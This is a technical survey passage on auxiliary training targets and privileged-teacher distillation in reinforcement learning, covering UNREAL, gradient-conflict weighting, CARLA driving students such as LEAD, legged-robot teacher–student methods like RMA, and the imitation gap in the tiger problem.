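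2. In reward prediction, it sees three frames and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Half of the examples come from moments with a reward, however rare those are in the game.
3. In value replay, it trains its value function again on recent experience.

On 13 levels in 3D environments like the mazes above, the average score rose from 54 to 87 percent of an expert human's, and the median from 45 to 92 percent. UNREAL matched the ordinary agent's best performance in a tenth as many steps on average. The saving in computation is smaller than the saving in steps, because the extra tasks also take computation.

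A person can describe what a pixel-control output means, but no one would explain a route through a maze by how much each square of the screen could change. Jaderberg and colleagues also tested a target with no human meaning, in which the network learned how to activate its own hidden units. This also helped in a preliminary test on one level.

By contrast, training the agent to reconstruct the image sped up learning at first on three maze levels but left the final score below that of the ordinary agent, even though anyone can check a reconstructed picture. Predicting how pixels would change worked better, and learning to control those changes worked best. Jaderberg and colleagues suspect that reconstruction made the network focus on irrelevant scenery, since rewarding objects are rarely in view. A useful target apparently has to relate to what the agent can do or gain, and being meaningful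 to humans is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

This does not show that readable targets are inferior. In the maze table, depth prediction beat UNREAL's reward prediction in all five mazes, though the clipped rewards put reward prediction at a disadvantage. Combining the two did about as well as depth prediction alone. Depth and reward prediction differed little on two simpler levels that required collecting fruit instead of finding a route. Mirowski and colleagues did not test pixel control, UNREAL's most distinctive task.

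### What the extra targets do to a representation

Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, offer a mathematical account of why even arbitrary targets can help. They start with an agent that learns a value function V by repeatedly adjusting each estimate towards the reward plus the estimated value of the next situation. Let P contain the probabilities of moving from one situation to another, and let γ be the discount on later rewards. After training time t, the remaining error is

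V_t − V = e^(−t(I − γP)) · (V₀ − V)

where V₀ is the initial estimate and I the identity matrix. This error is a sum of patterns across situations, the eigenvectors of P. A pattern with eigenvalue μ shrinks in proportion to e^(−(1−γμ)t). With γ = 0.9 and t = 10, a pattern with μ = 1 still has 37 percent of its original size, while one with μ = 0.5 has 0.4 percent. The patterns that last are those that change slowly as the agent moves around, such as a difference between two rooms with a narrow door between them. The value estimates therefore pick up the layout of the environment along the way, even if there is no reward at all.

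A deep network computes its values by multiplying a shared representation by output weights, and that representation can lose information about the layout. If rewards are rare, the network can fit them almost perfectly by predicting zero everywhere, with output weights close to zero. The gradient that reaches the representation is proportional to those weights, so learning nearly stops.

Extra value predictions can keep an agent learning a representation when there is no reward, but predicting the same value many times isn't enough. In the theory, the representation then picks up slowly changing patterns but shrinks towards zero. If each extra output instead predicts the value of a different, randomly generated reward, the representation settles at a useful, non-zero state. Lyle and Rowland prove this for an unlimited number of extra outputs with fixed weights. Real agents have a limited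 number and also train the weights, and the representation behaved differently in a small simulation of those conditions.

They then tested random rewards on Atari games. The method generally did well where rewards were sparse, including in the notoriously difficult Montezuma's Revenge and in a version of Pong that hid the negative rewards. It also unexpectedly improved results in games with frequent rewards, but it was unstable in Seaquest. These results agree with Zheng and colleagues' finding that random predictions could work about as well as hand-designed ones.

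The theory also suggests that human-chosen targets should do better than random rewards when the designer knows something about the true reward. Lyle and Rowland show that the features learned from random rewards are the best available, on average, if nothing is known about it. In Go, the designer knows exactly how the result depends on the board. Ownership of a point is a kind of value, the expected reward if only that point counted, so using Wu's targets is like replacing the random rewards with the 361 that matter. Depth and enemy presence are not values of any reward, and the theory doesn't yet cover them.

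### When the gradients conflict

An auxiliary loss can also pull the shared weights away from what the main task needs. Suppose a network has only two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, and the losses are

main = θ₁² + θ₂²
auxiliary = (θ₁ − 1)² + (θ₂ − 1)²

The main loss is lowest at (0, 0) and the auxiliary loss at (1, 1). At (3, 2), their gradients are (6, 4) and (4, 2), which point in almost the same direction, so adding the auxiliary loss speeds up learning. With a step size of 0.1, a step down the main gradient alone reduces the main loss from 13 to 8.32, while a step down the sum of both gradients reduces it to 5.96.

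At (0.5, 0.2), the gradient of the main loss is (1, 0.4) and that of the auxiliary loss is (−1, −1.6). Following the main gradient alone reduces the main loss from 0.29 to 0.19, but following the sum raises it to 0.35. If training continues with both losses, it ends at (0.5, 0.5), where the main loss is 0.5, so the auxiliary target that helped at the beginning does harm by the end.

Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, use the angle between the two gradients to decide when to drop the auxiliary loss. For gradients g and a, the cosine of the angle is

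cos(g, a) = (g · a) / (‖g‖ ‖a‖)

The cosine between the main and auxiliary gradients is 0.99 at (3, 2) and −0.81 at (0.5, 0.2). They add the auxiliary gradient when the cosine is zero or more and leave it out otherwise. They prove that, with small enough steps, training still converges to a minimum of the main loss, but the proof doesn't guarantee faster convergence.

One of their experiments began with a teacher that had learned to collect rewards of 5 and 10 points in small grid worlds. The researchers then removed the 10-point rewards and trained a student in the changed worlds, with imitation of the teacher as the auxiliary loss. They averaged scores over 1,000 worlds after 10,000 steps. A student that learned from reward alone scored slightly more than 1 point. A student that only imitated the teacher scored 0, because the teacher led it to places where the rewards had been removed.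 Adding the two losses gave about 1 point, and using the cosine to decide when to add them gave about 3.

When the teacher was perfect for the new task, however, simple addition worked better. The cosine is noisy because it comes from small samples, so the rule sometimes blocks helpful guidance. It can also react late. In a test with unrelated image categories, it took about 15,000 training steps to begin blocking the harmful task. In another test, the main task was to recognise handwritten digits and the auxiliary task was to recognise them rotated by 135 degrees. The error was 2.11 percent without the auxiliary task, 2.50 percent with it and 2.37 percent with the cosine rule, which removed only a third of the added error.

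The rule also accounts only for the immediate effect of each step. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a step that makes the main loss worse now could build features that improve it later. A cosine of exactly 1 isn't ideal either, because the auxiliary gradient then has the same effect as a larger step size.

### Limited capacity and badly chosen weights

Two tasks can also compete for space in the representation. Suppose the representation has room for only one number. The main task is to predict a quantity A, and the auxiliary task is to predict 3B, where A and B are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. With squared errors, storing A leaves an auxiliary loss of 9, and storing B leaves a main loss of 1. The auxiliary loss has weight λ, so training favours A when λ is below 1/9 and B when it is above. No mixture of the two has a lower total loss. Even at a modest-looking weight of λ = 0.2,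 the network discards everything it needs for the main task, although it could store both A and B if it had room for two numbers.

The threshold depends on the scale of the auxiliary target, so a weight that suits one target may be wrong for another. For pixel control, Jaderberg and colleagues searched weights between 0.01 and 0.1 in the 3D levels, but between 0.0001 and 0.01 on Atari, where the amount of on-screen change varies widely between games. In KataGo, one auxiliary target has eight times the weight of the main move prediction. This target is a flattened version of the same move probabilities, and it needs the large weight because its gradients become small once the network has learned it reasonably well.

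A smaller weight reduces the harm from a conflict but also the benefit. In the two-weight example, lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 cuts the final main loss from 0.5 to about 0.017. But the main loss after the first step from (3, 2) is then 8.07, hardly better than the 8.32 without any auxiliary loss. A weight that starts high and falls to zero would give both the fast start and the right end point, but it requires knowing roughly when the auxiliary task stops being useful, which the cosine rule is meant to detect.

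## Driving by imitating a teacher that sees the map

The Go and maze agents had to predict the extra variables. A driving model can also benefit from variables it never predicts, if it copies the decisions of a privileged teacher that uses them to decide how to drive. Chen, Zhou and colleagues tried this in *Learning by cheating* (2019), using CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with traffic, pedestrians and changing weather.

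### A teacher with a map, a student with a camera

An autopilot program that reads the simulator's internal state first drove 100 routes in one town, producing about four hours of driving, or 157,000 frames. For each frame, the dataset contains the camera image, the car's speed, a navigation command (follow the lane, turn left, turn right or go straight) and an overhead map of the surroundings.

The map has seven channels, one each for the road, lane boundaries, vehicles, pedestrians, and green, yellow and red traffic lights. Each channel is a grid of yes-or-no values, and each cell covers 20 centimetres.

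The teacher, a neural network, receives the map M and the speed v. For each command c it predicts waypoints, the positions the car should pass through next, and a simple controller turns these into steering, throttle and braking. If w stands for the positions the autopilot went on to pass through, the teacher's loss is

‖w − T_c(M, v)‖₁

which adds up the distances between predicted and actual coordinates.

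The autopilot drives almost perfectly, so its recordings don't show how to get back into the lane after a mistake. This is easy to fix when the input is a map. Chen and colleagues shifted the map by up to a metre, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and moved the waypoints to match, so the teacher learned to steer back. Doing the same with a photograph would require knowing what the camera would have seen from the new position.

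The student receives the speed and the image I from a single front camera. It neither sees the map nor has to predict it. Its loss is

Σ_c ‖P(S_c(I, v)) − T_c(M, v)‖₁

where P converts positions in the image into positions on the map. The sum runs over all four commands, although the car was following only one of them. The student first trains on the autopilot's frames. Then it drives by itself while the teacher labels every situation it reaches, as in DAgger. Skipping the first stage gives the same final accuracy but takes longer.

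### Why two imitation stages beat one

Chen and colleagues call their result counter-intuitive, since it isn't obvious why imitating twice should be easier than imitating a driver once from camera images. Their ablations show that the second stage doesn't help by itself. The table gives the share of routes completed in a town and weather not in the training data.

| Whom the student copies | All commands at once | On-policy labels | Success |
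|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | No | No | 20% |
| Teacher | No | No | 16% |
| Teacher | No | Yes | 64% |
| Teacher | Yes | No | 96% |
| Teacher | Yes | Yes | 100% |

The benchmark has 25 routes, so 4 points is about one route. Copying the teacher on the autopilot's frames was therefore no better than copying the autopilot. This makes sense because a good teacher's outputs on those frames are nearly the same as the autopilot's.

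Supervising all commands at once added 80 points by itself, and on-policy labels alone added 48. Together they added only 84, because they partly solve the same problem. On-policy labels added just 4 points when the student was already learning all the commands, while learning all the commands still added 36 points after on-policy training. If we average each change's gain when it is made first and when it is made second, the commands account for about 58 of the 84 points and the on-policy labels for 26.

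By this accounting, the map contributes nothing directly, but it makes the other two possible. A trained teacher can supply an action for any situation and any command, while a recording has only one per frame. When the autopilot turns left at a junction, the student can therefore also learn what to do if it suddenly had to turn right halfway through. Such a teacher is relatively easy to train because it gets the scene from the map and doesn't have to learn to see. The ablations don't show whether the on-policy gain required a learned teacher, because Chen and colleagues didn't have the autopilot label the student's situations directly.

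The 20 percent baseline is also weak. Earlier direct imitation models relied on noise added to the recorded trajectories, and this baseline was trained without it. CILRS, an earlier model trained with noise, completed 92 percent of the same routes, so the improvement over the best previous method was 8 percentage points. The advantage was larger on NoCrash, a harder benchmark that counts collisions as failures. In dense traffic, again in a new town and weather, success rose from 67 percent with CILRS to 85 percent.

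### Driving from a predicted map

Chen and colleagues also tested a more readable design, a concept bottleneck in which one network predicts the map from the image and another drives using the predicted map. It completed 32 percent of the routes in the new town and weather, or 62 percent when they trained it on new data with trajectory noise in a fifth of the frames. The student that copied the teacher for all commands reached 96 percent, also without on-policy training.

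The predicted maps were quite good on recorded frames. During driving, however, slightly unfamiliar views produced wrong maps, and the second network then failed. The student's task is easier because it needs to extract only what affects the waypoints. But an engineer could inspect the predicted map after a crash, whereas the student produces nothing comparable to inspect. In this experiment, routing the decision through readable variables worked better than copying the autopilot directly, but much less well than using those variables only in the teacher.

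### A pedestrian behind a van

For several years, better experts led to better students. On a later version of CARLA, Chen and colleagues' student completed 39 percent of the dense-traffic routes, close to its teacher's 45 percent, so the teacher was clearly limiting the student. By 2025 the best experts far outperformed their students. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) argued that the experts had become hard to imitate because they had too much information. The team modified PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert that uses the exact position and motion of everything around the car.

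Suppose a pedestrian is about to step out from behind a parked van. PDM-Lite brakes before the pedestrian comes into view, so the student's training data pair an image of a van with an instruction to stop, while most images of vans come with an instruction to continue. If one van in ten hides a pedestrian, the best the student can do is predict a 10 percent chance of stopping for every van, so it will usually drive on. It also gets little practice at braking for a pedestrian who suddenly appears, because the expert has already stopped by then. Nguyen and colleagues call this visibility asymmetry. Their modified expert, also named LEAD, ignores anyone the student's sensors can't detect. In an earlier draft, they describe the check, which counts how many pixels of each pedestrian or vehicle are visible to the camera.

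Even when the student can see the pedestrian, only the expert knows their exact speed. The expert may keep driving because it calculates that the pedestrian will clear the lane with half a metre to spare. A student that misjudges the walking speed by 0.3 metres per second will be wrong about the pedestrian's position by 0.6 metres after two seconds, so it can't tell this safe pass from a collision, a problem called uncertainty asymmetry. The LEAD expert leaves more room by braking for visible hazards nearby, even if they aren't on a collision course. It also drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and treats oncoming vehicles as larger than they are when it turns across traffic.

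The third mismatch is in route information. The expert follows a detailed route around the van, but the student receives only one target point, which can be up to 200 metres away. If that point is in the next lane, the student tends to steer straight for it and ignore the traffic. Nguyen and colleagues call this intent asymmetry, and they fixed it by giving the student the previous, current and next target points instead of restricting the expert. They also removed a small recurrent layer that had introduced the target point too late in the network for the student to weigh it properly against the rest of the scene.

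### What each change was worth

The main metric is the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 metres, and Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about 2 kilometres. Each row of the table adds a change to the row above it, and each student's score is an average over three training runs.

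| | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Student trained on PDM-Lite | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Trained on the LEAD expert instead | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Recurrent layer removed | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three target points | 42.1 | 89.3 |
| More data, more sensors, larger network | 62 | 95.2 |
| *PDM-Lite itself* | 73 | 97.0 |
| *LEAD expert itself* | 73 | 96.8 |

Restricting the expert accounts for 11.5 of the 39.5 points gained on the long routes, but only 1.4 of the 11.6 gained on the short ones. About half of the gain on each benchmark came from the last step, which added radar and increased the driving data from 40 to 73 hours, changes that have little to do with the expert.

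The second row is still the most informative, because the student's design and the amount of data stayed the same. According to the earlier draft, collisions with vehicles on the long routes fell from 1.37 to 0.65 per kilometre, and red-light violations fell from 0.58 to 0.05. The LEAD expert responds only to traffic lights within the camera's view, which probably explains much of the drop in red-light violations.

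The two experts drive about equally well, so their scores don't show that one is a much better teacher. An expert's score measures how good its decisions are given all the information it has, but a student can reproduce only the decisions whose reasons its own sensors can detect. In the terms that Bokov and colleagues use for privileged information, the hidden pedestrian has a large potential and almost no realization. The student can, however, learn to infer a visible pedestrian's position from the image.

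Hiding the pedestrian from the expert isn't a complete solution either. A careful human driver slows down beside a parked van because someone might be behind it. The student could learn to do the same, since it can see the van, but an expert that only ignores hidden people doesn't demonstrate this behavior. Nguyen and colleagues adjusted their expert by hand for CARLA and leave open whether the same principles apply to learned experts or human drivers.

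### CARLA in 2026

Students trained on LEAD's data have since caught up with the expert's driving score on Bench2Drive. *BridgeGuard* (2026) reports 96.8. Aghajanzadeh, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, reached 97.0 by adding a small language model, although they picked the best of several settings on the benchmark itself. Their success rate, which counts only routes completed without an infraction, is still only 89 to 90 percent, compared with the expert's 96.6. Differences between the top students are now hard to interpret. For example, *MOVER* (2026) beats an earlier published result by 0.18 points, which is less than the variation between training runs.

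*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) exceeded the expert's driving score with 97.7 and had a success rate of 92.7 percent. It combines a trained driving model with hand-designed skills, such as passing an obstacle. Coding agents refined these skills using records from the same benchmark. The system scored 52 on the Longest6 routes, which were not used in the refinement.

LEAD's student learned only from recorded drives. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that on-policy training could close more of the gap, and *OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) tried it on a camera-only version of that student. *OPTED* used a different simulator, built from recordings of real roads, and a privileged teacher trained by reinforcement learning. The student's score rose from 26.5 to 41.8 percent, whereas further imitation of recorded human driving lowered it to 12.8. The student's at-fault collision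 rate also rose, from 10.2 to 23.4 percent. A second student improved from 3.9 to 37.1 percent, but imitating the recordings alone had already brought it to 25.2.

*DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, extends the idea of supervising several commands at once. A privileged teacher shows how to drive the same scene towards several different goals. Students trained this way did better than students trained on human trajectories.

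High scores on CARLA partly reflect familiar situations. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) point out that its benchmarks usually test models on the same types of scenario they trained on. They built 100 pairs of routes that differ only in one unfamiliar element, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. Across seven learned models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8 percent on the unfamiliar versions. LEAD's student was not among them, but in a separate test on long routes through an unseen town, it had a driving score of only 3.5, compared with 36.3 for PDM-Lite. On-policy training may help. *RoG-DAgger* (2026), which adds it after ordinary imitation, had a success rate about 11 points higher than the language-based model SimLingo on *Fail2Drive*'s unfamiliar routes.

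One of the seven models, PlanT 2.0, reads the true positions of objects from the simulator, much like Chen and colleagues' teacher. It had the highest success rate of the seven on familiar routes, 85 percent, but fell to 58 percent on unfamiliar ones, below a model that used a camera and lidar. It often failed to stop when trucks or hay bales blocked the whole road, even though its input included their exact positions. Performance fell by less than 2 percent for a rule-based expert that Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended to handle the new scenarios. A learned teacher with a perfect map can therefore still teach a student the wrong actions, particularly in the unusual situations that on-policy training is likely to produce.

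## Legged robots trained with knowledge of the terrain

A car's camera shows most of what a driver needs to know, but a walking robot also depends on things that cameras measure poorly, such as how slippery the ground is and how hard each foot presses on it. A physics simulator has this information because it sets the friction and the payload, usually at random, and calculates the contact forces to work out how the robot moves.

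A real robot may have only joint sensors and an inertial sensor, which measures rotation and acceleration. But it can compare the movement it commanded with the movement that followed. If a 12-kilogram robot carries a 6-kilogram load, the same net force accelerates it only two thirds as much. A network that receives recent commands and joint movements can learn to detect such differences. It can't always identify the cause, though, because motors that are 9 percent too weak have nearly the same effect as an extra 1.2 kilograms.

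### Copying the teacher's actions and latent vector

Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to cross rough ground without cameras. Their teacher learned by reinforcement learning in simulation, where it received 71 privileged numbers. These included the friction and contact force at each foot, the height of nine points around each foot, and any outside force on the body. One part of the teacher's network turned these numbers into a latent vector l̄, a list of 64 values with no assigned meaning. Another part combined l̄ with the robot's ordinary sensor readings and chose an action ā.

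The student saw only the last two seconds of sensor readings. It produced its own latent vector l and action a, with the loss

‖a − ā‖² + ‖l − l̄‖²

The student trained on situations it reached itself, as in DAgger.

Lee and colleagues tested how much the teacher helped by training a student network with a 0.4-second memory directly by reinforcement learning. It could not walk on a slope or climb a step, whereas the same network learned to walk when it had a teacher. They reused the teacher's training settings here, so better tuning might have reduced the difference.

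They also trained a student without the second term of the loss, so it copied only the teacher's actions. It did about as well as the student trained with the full loss on slopes and when pushed sideways, but it succeeded less often on steps, probably because the latent vector contains information about a step's height, while the actions reflect it only in how high the teacher lifts a foot.

### Eight unnamed numbers or 17 physical quantities

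Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA* (short for Rapid Motor Adaptation), used a latent vector as the student's only target. Their teacher for the 12-kilogram A1 robot received a list e of 17 numbers: the payload's mass and position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the local terrain height. An encoder μ compressed them into eight values, z, and a policy π used these to choose an action:

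z = μ(e)
a = π(x, a′, z)

Here x is the robot's current state and a′ is its previous action. Reinforcement learning trained μ and π together, so z came to encode whatever information improved π's actions.

A second network then learned to estimate z from the last half second of states and actions, by minimising the squared error. During training, the robot walked using these estimates, so the data included what happened when they were wrong. This stage took 3 hours, compared with 24 for the teacher. On the real robot, π is unchanged but receives the estimate instead of the true z.

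Kumar and colleagues compared this with a network that estimated the 17 physical quantities directly. The table shows simulation results, averaged over three random starts with 1,000 episodes each.

| What the policy receives | Success | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|
| True latent vector (the teacher) | 76.2% | 1.35 m |
| Estimated latent vector | 73.5% | 1.34 m |
| No estimates, trained to cope with all conditions | 62.4% | 1.13 m |
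| Estimated physical quantities | 56.5% | 1.17 m |
| Teacher's policy without the estimator | 52.1% | 1.15 m |

The student with the latent target performed nearly as well as its teacher. The robot that estimated named physical quantities walked slightly farther than the one with no estimates but succeeded less often. Kumar and colleagues conclude that estimating these quantities is difficult and unnecessary. Training a network to estimate them penalises it for confusing a heavy load with weak motors, even when both call for the same action.

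The eight latent values were probably a better target than the 17 quantities because reinforcement learning had selected those values for their usefulness and discarded the rest of the information. The result doesn't show that readability made the 17 quantities a worse target. Rotating them into unreadable mixtures, like the radiologist's features in SVM+, would leave every squared error the same, so the target would be about as hard to learn.

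### Named estimates of the robot's own motion

Named quantities did better in an experiment in *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator* (2022). Ji, Mun and colleagues trained a policy for the Mini Cheetah robot together with an estimator of its body velocity, the height of each foot and the probability that each foot was touching the ground. The policy received these estimates along with the ordinary sensor readings.

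For comparison, they built a latent version modelled on RMA. Its encoder compressed the same three kinds of quantity, along with sensor readings, into 11 values. They also built a version that used named estimates, but they trained its policy first, on the true values, and then its estimator. The table shows how far each robot's motion in simulation deviated from its commands.

| Estimates | Forward (m/s) | Sideways (m/s) | Turning (rad/s) |
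|---|---|---|---|
| Named, trained with the policy | 0.111 | 0.071 | 0.122 |
| Named, trained after the policy | 0.136 | 0.100 | 0.120 |
| Latent, trained after the policy | 0.168 | 0.123 | 0.138 |
| None | 0.173 | 0.096 | 0.114 |

The fairest comparison of the targets is between the two middle rows, since both versions were trained in two stages. The named estimates gave smaller errors in all three directions. For forward motion, this improvement accounts for slightly more than half of the full method's advantage over the latent version, and training the two networks together accounts for the rest. Ji and colleagues suspect that a policy trained with its estimator learns to avoid situations where the estimates are unreliable. The versions in the middle rows aren't perfectly matched, because the latent estimator used a longer history and a different kind of network.

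Most of the benefit came from the velocity estimate. The full method's reward was 4.72, compared with 4.46 without any estimates. Removing only the velocity estimate lowered the reward to 4.56, while removing only the foot-height or contact estimate barely changed it (4.73 and 4.71, respectively). The foot-height estimate did make the robot lift its feet higher, which matters on rough ground.

Velocity is a much easier target than payload or motor strength. While a foot stays planted, the joint sensors measure its motion relative to the body, and the body moves in the opposite direction. The reward also depends directly on velocity, so velocity meets both criteria for choosing labels on composed tasks, relevance and ease of learning, while the strength of a single motor may meet neither.

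Two smaller comparisons also gave conflicting results. In *Learning to Hop for a Single-Legged Robot with Parallel Mechanism* (2025), a hopping robot could not follow speed commands using a latent vector alone. Combining the vector with named estimates of velocity and contact worked best, except when each hop took longer than 0.44 seconds, where the named estimates alone did at least as well. *Attention-Based Neural-Augmented Kalman Filter for Legged Robot State Estimation* (2026) tested three ways of representing slip when estimating a robot's motion. On soft ground unlike the training terrain, the rotation error was 1.48 with a learned latent signal, 3.76 with raw foot velocity and 4.24 with a handcrafted slip level. The slip level was the readable signal, and it may have done worse than the raw data because its definition didn't suit the new ground.

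None of these experiments compares a named variable with an unreadable version of the same information, so they can't isolate the effect of human meaning. Designers can also combine named and latent targets. The network in *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) estimates velocity and external force as named variables and uses ten latent values for everything else.

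### Friction before the first slip

Some quantities are impossible to estimate at first, whatever form the target takes. A foot stays in place as long as

sideways force ≤ μ · downward force

where μ now stands for the friction coefficient. If a foot presses down with 100 newtons and sideways with 20, it holds at any μ of 0.2 or more. The robot moves in exactly the same way on ground with a μ of 0.3 as on ground with 0.9, so its sensor history can only rule out values below 0.2. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Friction Coefficient Identification for Legged Robots on Slippery Terrain*, note that the contact force depends on μ only while the foot is sliding. The method in *Contact Surface Estimation via Haptic Perception* (2020) therefore starts with a high estimate and lowers it after a slip.

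Learned students have the same limitation. Lee and colleagues trained a separate network to read friction from their student's internal activations as ANYmal crossed a wet whiteboard. The estimate fell when the first foot began to slip and rose again about two seconds after the robot returned to normal ground, which matches the length of the student's memory. When Kumar and colleagues sent their robot across an oily plastic sheet, the latent values they plotted changed only once the robot started slipping. The robot still got across in 90 percent of attempts.

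Before the robot first slips, a student trained to minimise squared error does best by estimating the average friction. If μ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, the best estimate is 0.5, which is wrong in both cases. The teacher can step carefully on ice from the beginning, but the student can't know that it should. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) addresses this with an extra round of reinforcement learning in which the policy uses the imperfect estimates. The policy can then learn to be cautious when the latent vector is unreliable, and the paper reports better performance.

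### A student whose vision may be wrong

A blind robot has to bump into a step before it can react. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gave ANYmal a height map built from depth cameras or laser scans. Such maps are often wrong. For example, deep snow looks like solid ground, and a reflective floor can look like a trench.

The teacher received perfect terrain heights and 50 other privileged numbers. The student's height map contained artificial errors: ordinary noise in 60 percent of training episodes, large offsets in 30 percent, and noise so strong that the map was useless in 10 percent. The student had to copy the teacher's actions and also reconstruct the true heights and the other privileged quantities from its memory, so its second target was readable:

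‖a − ā‖² + 0.5 · ‖ŝ − s‖²

where s contains the true quantities and ŝ the reconstruction. The policy acts on the internal memory and never receives ŝ, which makes this an auxiliary loss.

A gate made of learned weights between 0 and 1 controls how much of the visual information enters that memory. On ordinary stairs, the gate reduced the difference between the student's and teacher's actions by 11 percent when the map was good and by 4 percent when it was very noisy. Miki and colleagues kept the reconstruction loss in all of these tests, so the tests don't show whether that loss helped the robot walk.

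The reconstruction let the researchers see what the robot had inferred. The reconstructed ground height dropped when ANYmal stepped onto a foam block that looked solid, and rose when it stepped onto a transparent block. With its sensors covered, the robot hit the first stair and then climbed the rest. With working sensors, it reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 centimetres, while the earlier blind controller began to fail at 20 centimetres.

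### Keeping the teacher

According to *SOLO* (2026), a standard way to train legged robots is to train a privileged teacher and then a student. This approach still has benefits in recent humanoid work. *HuMBLE* (2026) compared it with single-stage reinforcement learning on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. The single-stage policy reproduced recorded movements such as fast walking and turning in place, but with consistently higher error than the two-stage policy.

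Designers now often limit the teacher's inputs. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) gives the teacher's policy only quantities that the student can infer, and reserves the rest for a privileged critic. *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) withholds contact states from the teacher for the same reason. An ablation in *Athena-WBC* (2026) suggests that extra information can still be harmless. Giving the teacher more privileged variables while keeping the student's inputs fixed changed each of the student's four reported measures by at most 4 percent, improving some and worsening others.

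### Merging the stages or dropping the teacher

Other methods also let the student influence the teacher or learn from reward. *RAIWAY* (2026) describes Regularized Online Adaptation, which trains the teacher and student together and penalises the teacher for encoding information in its latent vector that the student can't predict from its sensor history. *STRIDER* (2026) trains the student in a single stage that combines the teacher's action labels, a latent target and reinforcement learning. In *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs* (2025), the student learns first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, and adjusting the whole student worked better than adjusting only the part that chooses actions.

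Mousa, Karavis and colleagues (2025), in *TAR*, instead train the student's representation of a situation to match the teacher's representation of the same situation and differ from the teacher's representations of other situations. They report that their student reached peak performance twice as fast as earlier methods and did better than a fully privileged teacher in unfamiliar conditions.

*PGTT* (2025) and *KiVi* (2025) drop the teacher and give privileged information only to the critic. The reason given in *PGTT* is that a student can inherit its teacher's faults. Chen, Wan and colleagues (2024) use no privileged information in *SLR*. Their robot learns its own latent vector from its sensor history, and they report better results than earlier methods that had privileged information.

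Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent ablation in *SleepWalking*. They train a blind humanoid in one stage, with an auxiliary loss for predicting its velocity, its noise-free sensor readings and the surrounding terrain heights one step ahead. The policy never receives these predictions. The terrain gets harder during training as the robots improve, so the level they reach measures their skill.

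| Policy | Highest average terrain level | Forward speed error |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, no memory | 4.15 | 0.587 |
| Estimates given to the policy (DreamWaQ) | 4.82 | 0.485 |
| Auxiliary predictions | 5.54 | 0.567 |
| Reward only, with the true height map | 5.89 | 0.557 |

Robots trained with the auxiliary predictions reached harder terrain than robots trained with DreamWaQ, an earlier method that feeds the policy a velocity estimate and a latent vector. The DreamWaQ robots followed speed commands more accurately, perhaps partly because they were on easier ground. The two methods also use different network designs, so this comparison doesn't show that predicting a variable is better than receiving an estimate of it.

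The ablation is better controlled because Pan and colleagues retrained the same network without the auxiliary loss. Reward, terrain level and speed tracking all got worse. Removing only the terrain targets or only the robot-state targets hurt performance less, probably because joint movements already carry information about the terrain. The experiment supports using named targets, but it did not include a two-stage method, so it doesn't show whether a teacher would have done better.

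## When a privileged teacher loses to direct reinforcement learning

A robot detects slippery ground just by walking, because its feet slip. In other tasks, an agent has to take extra actions to get the information it needs, and a teacher that is given this information from the start never demonstrates those actions.

The tiger problem is the standard example. A tiger is equally likely to be behind either of two closed doors. The agent loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door and earns 10 for opening the other. It can also listen any number of times, losing 1 point each time. Each listen correctly indicates the tiger's door 85 percent of the time.

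A teacher that can see the tiger opens the other door immediately and always earns 10 points. A student that can't see it gets the label "open left" in half of the episodes and "open right" in the other half, so it learns to pick a door at random. Its expected score is

½ · 10 − ½ · 100 = −45

It would do much better to listen until one side leads by two. The odds of being right are then 0.85² to 0.15², which is a probability of 97 percent. Two listens in a row agree 74.5 percent of the time, and otherwise the count is level again, so the agent needs 2 / 0.745 ≈ 2.7 listens on average. The expected score is

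0.97 · 10 − 0.03 · 100 − 2.7 ≈ 4

(Waiting for a lead of three is better still, at about 5.2.)

DAgger doesn't fix this failure. If the student happens to listen, the teacher labels the new situation with the safe door, so the student learns which door to open after hearing something. But the teacher never labels the start of an episode "listen", because it doesn't need to gather information. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) cites the tiger problem as the classic case of this failure.

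### Averaging over what the student can't see

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, give a general formula for what such a student learns. If o is everything the student has observed and s is the full state, perfect imitation leads to

π_student(o) = E[π_teacher(s) | o]

A student that imitates the teacher learns the average of the teacher's action probabilities over all the states that fit the student's observations. The difference between the two policies is called the imitation gap.

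The gap can be large even when no single action is dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end and can see only a short distance. Suppose each end is 10 steps away and the agent sees one step ahead. The teacher knows where the goal is, so the student's labels are "left" and "right" equally often, and it learns to wander at random until it sees an end. That takes 81 steps on average, plus another 10 to reach the goal. Walking straight toward one end, and turning back if the goal isn't there, takes an average of 19 steps in total.

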